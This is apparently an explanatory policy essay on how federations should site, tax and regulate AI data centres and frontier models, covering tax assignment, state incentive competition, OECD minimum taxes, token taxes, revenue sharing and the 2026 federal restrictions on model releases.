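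When electricity customers across a region share the cost of supplying a data centre, a county can have a financial reason to approve it even if the project costs the region more than it is worth. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on new power lines for a data centre and recovers the money equally from a million customers, 50,000 of whom live in the county that approved it. The county's residents pay $5 million and everyone else pays $95 million, so the county comes out ahead if the data centre brings it more than $5 million in tax revenue.

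Pennsylvania's new law deals sensibly with both problems. It requires data centres to pay for their own energy infrastructure, so a county can't pass that cost on to neighbouring counties. It also makes local consent a condition of a state permit, which gives the people who live beside a data centre a veto. The veto may still block some projects that would do more good than harm, unless the developer offers residents enough to change their minds.

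Congress could also limit local governments' power to block data centres. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues that Congress should not preempt rules on running data centres, because states and localities have long experience with electricity, water and land. The federal law on mobile phone masts takes a middle course. Since 1996, local governments have kept control over where masts go, but they may not shut out mobile service altogether, and they must justify each refusal in writing with substantial evidence.

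Congress has a weaker reason to override a county's refusal of a data centre than a town's refusal of a phone mast, at least until refusals cover most of the places with enough spare power. A mast has to stand near the people who use it, so one refusal can leave a gap in the network, whereas most data centres can serve customers from another state. Requiring counties to give written reasons for a refusal would limit them less than overriding it. It would also address a complaint in Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) that communities need clearer information about how these projects would affect them.

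## Which level should tax AI profits, computing power and automated production

A county that approves a data centre can also tax it. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects about $1.3 billion from its data centres this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). But most of the companies that use these data centres have headquarters in other states, and their customers live all over the world. Their software may also replace workers who pay income tax in still other places. Several governments can therefore claim a share. Tax assignment is the question of which level of government should levy which tax.

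### Musgrave's rules

The economist Richard Musgrave set out the standard rules in 1983, in an essay called *Who should tax, where, and what?* (reprinted in 1998). They depend on the tax base, which is whatever a government charges a tax on, such as wages or land:

- Local governments should tax bases that can't easily move.
- Central government should levy the taxes meant to redistribute income.
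- Central government should also tax bases that are very unevenly spread, such as oil.
- Local governments should avoid taxes whose yield swings from year to year.
- Any level can charge people for services that it provides to them.

The rule on redistribution also comes from mobility. Von Hagen explains that local governments compete for rich taxpayers by offering low tax rates, while poor people move to places that offer more support, so local governments on their own would redistribute too little.

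Oil deposits can't move, which favours a local tax, but few places have them, which favours a central one. The Forum of Federations (2016) accepts that no single assignment of taxes is best, because the principles for assigning them can conflict.

### Four possible tax bases

Governments could tax AI companies' profits, the computing power they use, the AI services they sell, or the production that other companies automate.

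Profits include a normal return, which is the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile, and economic rent, which is anything above that. If a data centre makes $3 billion a year in profit and investors would have built it for $1 billion a year, the rent is $2 billion. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) points out that a tax on rents doesn't discourage investment, while a tax on the normal return does. The two are hard to tell apart, because a large profit may only compensate investors for the risk of losing everything.

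| Base | Who pays | How easily it moves | Where it gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profits and rents | Developers, chip makers, cloud companies | Easily, at least on paper | A few companies' home countries, and tax havens |
| Computing power | Data centre owners | Easily before construction, hardly at all after | Places with land and electricity |
| AI services sold | Customers, through the seller | Only if customers move | Wherever people buy them |
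| Automated production | Employers | Slowly, as they build new sites | Industrial regions |

Under Musgrave's rules, national governments should tax profits, either alone or together. A state or large city can tax services sold to its residents. Taxes on computing power are harder to assign because a company can choose where to build a data centre but can't easily move it afterwards. Automated production poses a similar problem, though a factory owner may have closer ties to a place than a cloud company does.

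A tax on AI profits would currently raise less than people might expect. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

### How mobility limits the rate

Suppose a base is worth 100 when nobody taxes it, and at tax rate t it shrinks to 100(1 − et). The number e measures how quickly the base leaves or disappears as the rate rises. Revenue is the rate multiplied by what remains:

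R = 100t(1 − et).

Raising the tax rate increases revenue at first, but eventually the loss of tax base outweighs the gain. Revenue peaks where 1 − 2et = 0, which gives a rate of t = 1/(2e) and revenue of 25/e.

Suppose e is 10 for a county, 2.5 for a nation and 1 for a worldwide agreement. It is highest for the county because a company can easily build in the next one. The rates that raise the most revenue are then 5% for the county, 20% for the nation and 50% for the worldwide agreement. The table shows what each would collect at all three rates.

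| Tax rate | County | Nation | World agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A county that charged even 10% would have nothing left to tax.

Each government loses half of its base at its revenue-maximising rate. Most of what a county loses moves to other counties, so the country loses little. Under a world agreement, activity can't move elsewhere, so the lost half never happens at all. A world agreement therefore shouldn't aim for the most revenue. Raising its rate from 20% to 50% would add 9 in revenue but destroy another 30 of the base.

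The values of e are invented, and real ones depend on what a government taxes. For bare land e is close to zero, so a county can tax it about as well as a nation can. But an AI developer could respond to a 50% tax on its rent by booking the profit in another country, even if the tax didn't stop it from investing.

### The case for keeping governments short of money

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan reversed this reasoning in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They imagined a government, which they called Leviathan, that raises as much revenue as it can, whatever its citizens want. People who expect such a government have reason to welcome mobility, because it can take less from companies and families that are able to leave.

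In the example above, suppose citizens want public services worth 10. A Leviathan with worldwide power would take 25 and waste 15. The national government would take 10. The county could raise only 2.5, leaving citizens 7.5 short. So mobility can restrain a greedy government, but it also restrains one that is doing what voters asked.

The restraint also works unevenly. A cloud company can threaten to build elsewhere, but most homeowners can't, so a government that loses revenue from the company may charge homeowners more. *The Power to Tax* itself suggests another weakness. In an open economy, people choosing which taxes to allow will consider how much of each tax outsiders would pay, and a county full of data centres that serve the rest of the world is well placed to pass its taxes on to them.

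### Loudoun County's windfall

Loudoun County taxes data centre equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value each year, more than five times its $0.805 rate on land and buildings (Blue Ridge Leader, *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget*). Data centres provide 38% of the county's general fund revenue from under 3% of its land, according to county slides in Rizer (2025), *Workloads Watts Where They Land*. The Loudoun Coalition, a civic group, puts the share at 45% in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), but it counts only local taxes.

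Residents have gained from a lower tax rate on land and buildings. The rate was $1.285 in fiscal 2012, and the owner of a house assessed at $700,000 now pays $3,360 a year less than at that rate. But a retired teacher told Marketplace in *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year if that would stop the data centres.

Servers lose value quickly, which weakens them as a tax base. If an assessor halved the value of $100 million of servers every year, the tax on them would fall from $4.15 million to about $520,000 in the fourth year. Loudoun has therefore had to keep approving new data centres to maintain its revenue, and residents increasingly oppose them. The revenue is also hard to forecast. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*, the county overestimated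 it one year because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than planned, then underestimated it the next. The county has since set up a revenue stabilization fund.

By Musgrave's rules, this is a poor local tax because the base is very unevenly spread and the yield is unstable. But a data centre can't move once it is running, and its neighbours put up with the noise and the power lines. A reasonable compromise would let the county keep enough to compensate residents and pay for local services, and share the rest across the state.

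Neighbouring Prince William County shows how low e can be after construction. It raised its rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 for fiscal 2026 and expected $18 million more from data centres, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). That forecast implies about $4 billion of taxable equipment and almost no departures. Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* describes a further increase to $4.50. Companies that expect such increases will take them into account before they build, so a county can't rely on a low e for ever.

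### Why states give the revenue away

State governments compete for data centres before construction, when e is high. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) reports that 37 states offered dedicated incentives in early 2026, and all exempted data centres from at least some sales tax. When Virginia approved its exemption in 2008, officials expected it to cost about $1.5 million a year. It cost $65 million in fiscal 2017 and $750 million in 2023, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. Georgia has raised its cost estimate for fiscal 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*.

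Suppose a developer will build a data centre in one of two equally suitable states. The project would bring the chosen state $100 million in sales tax and $40 million in other benefits. If both states charge the full tax, each has an even chance of winning the project and can expect $70 million. But if one state cuts its tax to $90 million, it wins the project and gains $130 million. The other state then has reason to cut to $80 million, and so on. When both have cut the tax to zero, each can expect only $20 million, and either would still gain by adding a small subsidy.

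Defenders of the exemptions have a decent argument unrelated to competition. States generally don't charge sales tax on a factory's machines, because the tax would add to the price of everything the factory makes. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that servers deserve the same treatment, but that states went wrong by offering the exemption as an incentive, with minimum investments that large companies can easily meet.

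It is less clear whether exemptions attract many data centres. In E&E News's *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*, an industry group says that repealing exemptions creates uncertainty and hurts a state's market. That is probably true at the margin, but Loudoun's cluster began along an existing fibre network nearly 30 years ago, about a decade before Virginia had an exemption.

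Virginia also shows how one level of government can bear the cost of a tax break that benefits another. The state exempts data centres from sales tax while Loudoun County collects property tax from them, so the county has little reason to ask whether the exemption is worth its cost. In SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, one state legislator proposed that localities that want data centres should provide the incentives themselves. In 2026 the state instead kept the exemption and added the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

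Few states want to be the first to stop offering tax breaks to data centres. Of the 38 that offered incentives by June, 28 had considered cutting them during the year, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). The think tank CBPP counts 17 states where such bills failed. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes that federal policymakers disqualify data centres from state and local tax breaks. This would stop states from undercutting each other and leave the revenue with them. But ordering states not to grant exemptions comes close to ordering them to tax, so Congress might have to make the ban a condition of federal funding to satisfy the anti-commandeering rule.

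### Taxing customers instead of servers

A city can tax computing without driving away data centres if it taxes their customers. Chicago applies its tax on leased property to cloud computing. In 2025 the city raised the rate for cloud services from 9% to 11%, and expected the increase to bring in about $128 million. The rate rose again to 15% in January 2026. A Chicago company pays the tax even when the software it rents runs on a server in Oregon, so moving the server would not reduce the bill.

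The customer can still move, or say that its staff use the software in the suburbs. In 2017 the Illinois Supreme Court limited what the city can do about this. Chicago had told car rental companies just outside its borders to collect the lease tax from customers who lived in the city, assuming they would drive there. The court held that a home-rule city couldn't tax transactions outside its borders based on such an assumption.

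National governments have used the same approach for large internet companies. Digital services taxes apply to revenue from a country's users, whether or not the company has an office or makes a profit there. France charges 3%. The United Kingdom charges 2% on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and collected about £800 million in the 2024–25 tax year. A chatbot subscription doesn't obviously fit any of the three British categories.

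Digital services taxes are crude because they fall on revenue and ignore costs. If a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a 2% tax takes a fifth of that profit. If a developer is losing money, the tax adds to its loss. These taxes have also caused trade disputes, since most of the companies that pay them are American. Canada dropped its 3% tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

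### The OECD's two pillars in 2026

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a replacement for digital services taxes. They negotiated it through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it has two parts, called pillars.

Pillar One would let countries tax part of the profit that very large companies make from customers within their borders. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and reallocate a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. For example, a company with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €40 billion has €30 billion of profit above that threshold, so countries would share the right to tax €7.5 billion. A country with 5% of the company's sales could tax €375 million of that. The OECD published a treaty text in 2023, but it can't take effect without the United States, which has not joined.

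Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% for companies with at least €750 million in revenue, and dozens of countries have put it into law. A company that moves €1 billion of profit from a country that charges 25% to one that charges nothing saves €250 million without the minimum tax, but only €100 million with it. In the earlier formula, the agreement lowers e for every country in it.

The largest AI companies are now outside part of this system. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let one country top up the tax on profits booked in another, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Countries can still charge these groups 15% on profits booked within their own borders. The exemption weakens the minimum and lets the United States, which has the most AI profits to tax, decide much of how those profits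 are taxed.

### Taxes on compute and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax as AI replaces human work, and they divide the change into two stages.

In the first stage, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the authors recommend taxing consumption. In the second, AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so a tax on human consumption would miss that output. The authors model a government that supports people by taxing an AI entity that owns all capital. A higher tax lets people consume more now but slows the capital's growth. Under a standard assumption about how people value consumption, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the capital would have grown by 20% in a year, that tax takes about a quarter of the growth.

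They would therefore tax AI services sold to consumers first and computing power mainly later. Their model has a single government, so it doesn't show which level should do this. A tax on computing power would probably need wide agreement, because capital could otherwise leave. Ostertag (2026) makes this objection to a national compute tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*.

American politicians are proposing taxes before the second stage. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and old people.

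The main economic objection to a token tax is that most tokens are an input to something else. Suppose a publisher can have a book translated by AI for $100 or by a person for $105. A 10% token tax raises the AI price to $110, so the publisher hires the person. The translation then costs $5 more than it needs to, and the government collects nothing from the token tax. Under a value-added tax, the publisher would reclaim the tax and only readers would pay, which is why Korinek and Lockwood want token taxes to exempt businesses.

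The translator might see reduced AI use as a success. Korinek and Lockwood accept that when redistribution is costly, a government can have good reason to discourage technology that replaces workers, at least while workers still earn significant wages. But a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, as Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, so it can't also raise a lot of money.

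Tokens are also hard to count. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone can identify one token when companies can divide and rearrange them in countless ways. One model may split a page into 1,000 tokens and another may split the same page into 1,300, so a developer could cut its tax by making tokens longer. "One robot" is no easier to define. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price avoids the counting, but it is still hard to apply to AI that a company gives away or bundles with other software.

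Some groups would rule out such taxes. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* presents a model state law that would forbid taxes specifically on AI computing power and discourage cities from taxing AI differently from other technology.

### Who collects and who benefits

The government that collects a tax doesn't have to keep the money. This makes it much easier to decide which level should levy a tax, because a central government can set a rate it can sustain and pass the revenue to lower levels. It can also let regions add a small flat rate to the national tax, as the World Bank paper *Fiscal federalism* suggests for income taxes.

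Germany shares revenue between its states by adjusting how much value-added tax each receives. Since 2020, states with above-average tax capacity per head have lost 63% of the excess, and those below average have received 63% of their shortfall. If two equally large states have tax capacities of 120 and 80, the adjustment brings them to 107.4 and 92.6, and federal grants raise the poorer one to about 98. Bavaria, which gave up nearly €10 billion in 2024, has challenged the system in the Constitutional Court. The system also weakens the states' incentive to collect tax, because they run the tax offices and a small state that collects an extra euro by auditing an AI company may keep only about 37 cents of it.

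Canada leaves more of the revenue with the region that has the resource. Provinces own their oil and gas and keep the royalties. The federal government funds equalisation payments to poorer provinces (C$26.2 billion in 2025–26) from its general revenue, so Alberta's government pays nothing directly. The formula for these payments counts at most half of a province's resource revenue. But Albertans help fund equalisation through their federal taxes, and in a non-binding provincial referendum in 2021, about 62% of voters supported removing it from the constitution.

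Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund and pays residents an equal yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. People in other states get nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national fund on this model, with a one-time tax that would give the public half of the shares in leading AI companies, according to TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*. Oil deposits can't move, but founders who expect the tax to be repeated might start their next company abroad.

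### If wages shrink and profits gather in a few places

According to Ramzanali, about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If workers receive 60% of a country's income and pay 30% of it in tax, their taxes raise 18% of national income. If their share falls to 30%, the same tax rate raises 9%. To replace the lost revenue, the government would need about 13 cents more from each dollar of capital income.

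The national government might still be able to cope with the loss of wages. Gordon and Patel describe a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers projected US federal debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP after three decades. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and most of the gains go to the rich. Debt still rises far above today's level, but faster growth helps the federal budget more than lost wages hurt it.

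A state or city can't count on the same result, because its workers may lose their wages while the profits appear elsewhere. Suppose ten equal states each collect 100 from taxes on wages. AI halves this to 50 everywhere, and taxes on AI profits bring in 500, all in one state. The other nine states now collect half as much as before, although the country's total is unchanged.

| Arrangement | State with the AI companies | Each of the other nine |
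|---|---|---|
| Every state keeps its own revenue | 550 | 50 |
| German-style 63% adjustment | 266.5 | 81.5 |
| Centre taxes the profits and shares them equally | 100 | 100 |

A dividend like Alaska's would leave the first row unchanged, since the fortunate state would share the money only among its own residents. Equalisation payments like Canada's would help the other nine states, but if the federal government couldn't tax the AI profits itself, it would have to raise much of the money from those states' own residents.

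Equal shares may be too generous, because the host state needs some reward for accepting data centres and for enforcing the tax. It would be wise to agree on the formula while nobody knows which state will have the profits. Bavaria, a net recipient until the 1980s, supported German equalisation when it was poor.

Nothing like the German system exists between countries, and Pillar One would have moved only a small part of the profit. The Philippines has charged 12% value-added tax (VAT) on foreign digital services since 2025, which lets it tax the AI that Filipinos buy. But if an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with software from California, the Philippines loses the workers' income tax and cannot charge VAT on the software, because the sale takes place entirely in the United States.

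## Whether crises and new technology centralise federations

If a national government collects the taxes on AI profits and shares the revenue with states, it can later attach conditions to the money. States would then lose some control over policy without a constitutional amendment. This gradual movement of power from lower to higher levels of government is called centralizing drift.

### How to measure drift

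Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, measure how freely a state or province can make binding decisions. They score three kinds of autonomy from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most freedom:

- Legislative autonomy is control over making the laws in a field.
- Administrative autonomy is control over how officials carry out laws, including those the centre has made.
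- Fiscal autonomy covers a state's own revenue, its freedom to tax and borrow, and how many of its grants come with conditions.

Many earlier studies measured centralisation only by the states' share of public revenue or spending, which can mislead. If a state spends $1 billion on AI tutors, its share of public spending is the same whether its own legislature or the federal government supplies the money and picks the software.

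Under this definition, a central government that starts doing something new has not centralised the federation if the states keep all their freedom.

### Five explanations

In 1927 the German finance official Johannes Popitz described an "attraction" of the central budget. He argued that tasks and money move towards the central government because voters come to expect similar services everywhere and because it has the taxes that raise the most revenue.

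Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman studied British public spending since 1890 in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). People resist higher taxes in normal times but accept them during a war. Afterwards they are used to paying more, and the government finds new purposes for the money. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes a ratchet in which governments give up some of their emergency powers after a crisis, but laws, precedents and changed beliefs remain. For example, Congress passed a statute in 1917 that gave President Wilson wide financial powers to fight Germany, and President Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933.

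The economist Roland Vaubel distrusted federal constitutional courts, whose judges gain influence when federal power grows. The last explanation is that markets outgrow regional regulators. As transport and communications improve, companies operate across more borders, and the harms they cause spread across more borders too.

| Explanation | What should happen after a crisis |
|---|---|
| Popitz's attraction | The central share keeps growing, as it would have anyway |
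| Displacement effect | Spending falls but settles above its old level |
| Higgs's ratchet | Agencies shrink, but legal powers remain for the next crisis |
| Centralising courts | Powers that the court has approved stay at the centre |
| Larger markets | Power stays at the centre if the activity still crosses borders |

All five explanations are consistent with a power staying at the centre, so that outcome doesn't show which is right. Cases where the power returns completely are better evidence because they count against the ratchet.

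### Six federations from their foundation to 2010

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, scored Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States at ten-year intervals. They produced 3,871 scores across 22 policy areas and five fiscal categories. The scores rely partly on judgement, though outside experts reviewed them.

Five of the six federations became more centralised, mainly in law-making. Every legislative change in Australia and Switzerland favoured the centre, as did 89% of those in the United States. Most changes were small, and over three quarters of the legislative ones moved a score by a single point. States generally kept more control over their money than over their laws, and they increasingly administered policies that the centre had designed.

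Canada was the exception. It began as the most centralised of the four federations founded before the First World War and ended as the least centralised of all six. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to Quebec's separate national identity, and also to the provinces being few, mostly large and run by powerful executives. Formal protections mattered little. Canada's provinces kept more autonomy than Australian, Swiss and American states, even though those states, unlike the provinces, hold every power that their constitutions don't assign elsewhere.

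The study only mildly supports the idea that crises drive centralisation. Many centralising steps came in years without a crisis, similar shocks had different effects in different federations, and federal governments gave back some wartime powers afterwards. For example, the federal governments of Australia and Canada both took over income tax in the early 1940s to pay for the war. The Australian government kept it, partly by withholding grants from any state that levied its own. The Canadian government had only rented the tax from the provinces. Quebec brought back its own income tax in 1954, and the other provinces began setting their own rates again in 1962.

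New technology had equally uneven effects. Motor vehicles led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States, but not in Canada. Changes in the media centralised regulation in Switzerland, while German states responded by coordinating their rules. Similarly, New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's law on frontier AI.

Courts strongly influenced the division of powers, as Vaubel expected, but did not always favour the centre. Six countries are too few to separate all these causes, and Dardanelli and colleagues chose federations that had been continuously democratic. In *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/centralization in federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues extend the method to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan.

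### Why another index shows regions gaining power

The Regional Authority Index, which Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and others built, seems to contradict the six-federation study. It covers 81 countries from 1950 to 2010, and regional governments gained authority in many of them.

Both findings can be right because they are mostly about different countries. France, Italy and Spain began the period with nearly all power at the centre, then created or strengthened elected regional governments. Old federations such as Switzerland began with much regional power and lost some of it. The two groups can therefore become more alike.

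The index is also a poor guide to how much regional governments can still decide, though a good one to whether countries create them. It gives most weight to formal institutions, such as whether a region has its own assembly and which taxes it may levy. If Congress overrides a California law on AI, California keeps its legislature and its taxes, so its score may not change. Dardanelli and colleagues point out that the index's scores for regional self-rule stayed the same in Canada, Switzerland and the United States for 60 years, although other research found substantial changes there.

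### American radio from 1912 to 1934

Congress first required radio stations to have a federal licence in 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Wilson closed private stations or put them under navy control. The navy wanted to keep them after the war, but Congress refused, and the owners had their stations back by March 1920. The president kept the legal power to take them over in another war, as Higgs would expect.

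The lasting change came in peacetime. Broadcasting grew quickly after 1920, and in 1926 a federal court ruled that the Commerce Department could not hold a station to its assigned frequency. Some stations then moved to frequencies they preferred and interfered with each other's broadcasts. Later that year a state judge in Chicago protected one station from another's interference, so state courts might have developed their own rules. Congress instead created the Federal Radio Commission in February 1927.

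The commission was meant to have full licensing power for only a year, after which much of it would pass to the Commerce Department. Congress kept extending the period, and in 1934 it replaced the commission with a permanent one. The federal government therefore kept this peacetime power, although it returned the wartime power to companies rather than states.

Larger markets explain centralisation better than crises do. Radio waves cross state lines, so two states can't give the same frequency to powerful stations near their border without interference. Frontier AI also has large spillovers, but it doesn't create this physical conflict. For example, California and New York can both require a developer to report the same incident.

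### Emergency powers in the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments in several federations centralised decisions during the pandemic, and most of the new powers lapsed. In March 2020 Switzerland's federal government declared an "extraordinary situation", which let it act without consulting the cantons. It ended the extraordinary situation three months later. In April 2021 Germany's parliament passed a law imposing curfews and closures in any district where weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people. The law expired at the end of June, and the states took charge again. But the Constitutional Court upheld it that November, which gives a future government a precedent.

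During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states mostly decided for themselves when to close schools and businesses. The national government took some unusual steps, but the Supreme Court, itself a federal institution, ended the federal halt on evictions in August 2021 and blocked the federal vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022.

Spending fits the displacement effect better. US federal spending rose from about 21% of national output in 2019 to over 30% in 2020, and was still about 23% in 2024. An ageing population and higher interest payments explain at least part of the increase between 2019 and 2024.

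Emergency powers probably returned so readily because the emergency had clearly ended. An AI emergency may not end so clearly. Once one company can train a model that finds serious software flaws, others will soon be able to do the same, and a government can always argue that the danger remains.

### Federal control of model releases in 2026

In 2025, Wu described American states as leading AI regulation while the federal government played a secondary role. That changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

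President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
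3. The government helps developers choose the partners that get early access.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the government test because a workable mandatory system would need one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

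David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June. According to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the government lifted the controls on both models four days later.

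Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because developers have seen what can happen if they refuse. In October, the think tank's Adam Conner pointed out in Lawfare that the administration still hadn't published its voluntary framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

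The threat may have made OpenAI cooperate, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government and might have agreed anyway. Still, a request is harder to refuse two weeks after a competitor had to withdraw its best models.

### Centralizing drift or national security

The power to stop a dangerous model already falls to national government or a higher level, because its effects can spill across borders and the evidence can be secret. Defence and foreign affairs were also among the most centralised fields in all six federations from the beginning.

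The export controls moved power from companies to the federal government, and arguably from Congress to the president, but the states lost no legal power in June. California could still require Anthropic to publish its safety plans and report incidents. The controls therefore did not centralise the federation under Dardanelli and colleagues' definition.

Power could still drift to the federal government. If Congress made federal review mandatory and thorough, developers could argue that it left no room for state safety laws, as courts have held for nuclear power. States would also find it hard to challenge a federal decision that relied on a classified test. The executive order directs agencies to help state and local authorities get AI tools for cyber defence, but this doesn't give those authorities a say in deciding which models are safe.

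The government's legal case was weaker than its claim to authority over the subject. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, while the department's letter covered nearly all foreign nationals. The department also treated access to a model as an export of the model, although users receive answers rather than the model's weights, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

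Commerce could reply that foreign companies use a model's answers to train their own models, so access gives away some of the technology. But its rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could work out the underlying code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators doubted that existing law covered it.

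An article in Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. They had little opportunity to do so in June, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after a company sued on 23 June. A government can therefore use a legally doubtful power briefly and still threaten to use it again, which closely resembles Higgs's ratchet.

With the June controls, the administration seems to have used a legitimate federal power without adequate rules. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. But the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts. Without a public standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was a security decision or a punishment.

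### What slows drift

In *The Robust Federation*, the political scientist Jenna Bednar argues that federations need several safeguards because each one is weak. Voters can punish a government that takes too much power, courts can rule against it, parties and legislatures can restrain it from within, and states can refuse to cooperate. Mild safeguards help against small encroachments, over which a state would hardly risk open conflict, and one safeguard can catch what another misses.

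If voters, judges, legislators and states each have an independent 40% chance of stopping an encroachment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If secrecy halves each chance to 20%, the combined chance falls to 59%. Secrecy is especially harmful because it weakens all four safeguards at once. Publishing the AI framework, with only the dangerous details removed, would therefore strengthen them all.

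Dardanelli and colleagues found that no single formal protection reliably prevented centralisation. This is consistent with Bednar's argument but doesn't prove that a combination of protections would work. Bednar also stresses a public culture that values federalism. Canada suggests that such a culture matters a great deal, but legislation can't create a sense of nationhood like Quebec's.

Sunset clauses are easier to enact. Germany's pandemic law expired on time, whereas Congress kept renewing the Radio Commission because stations were still interfering with each other. A sunset clause makes someone decide whether the reason for a power still exists, though it doesn't guarantee that the power will return to the states. For AI, Congress could let the president suspend a model for 30 days and require a judge's approval and a published explanation for any extension. The Center for American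 Progress similarly proposes a temporary power with disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that the government needs a standard way to evaluate models, as well as remedies in proportion to the problem. For instance, if a fault affects only one ability, the developer could disable that ability while it fixes the model.

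Fiscal independence also protects states, because a state with enough revenue of its own can refuse a conditional grant and keep its AI law. In both Australia and the United States, the central government expanded its own revenue and then used such grants to limit what states could do. If AI reduced states' revenue from wage taxes, fewer could afford to refuse these grants. Giving states a share of national taxes on AI profits would protect their independence only if the law fixed the shares and attached no conditions.
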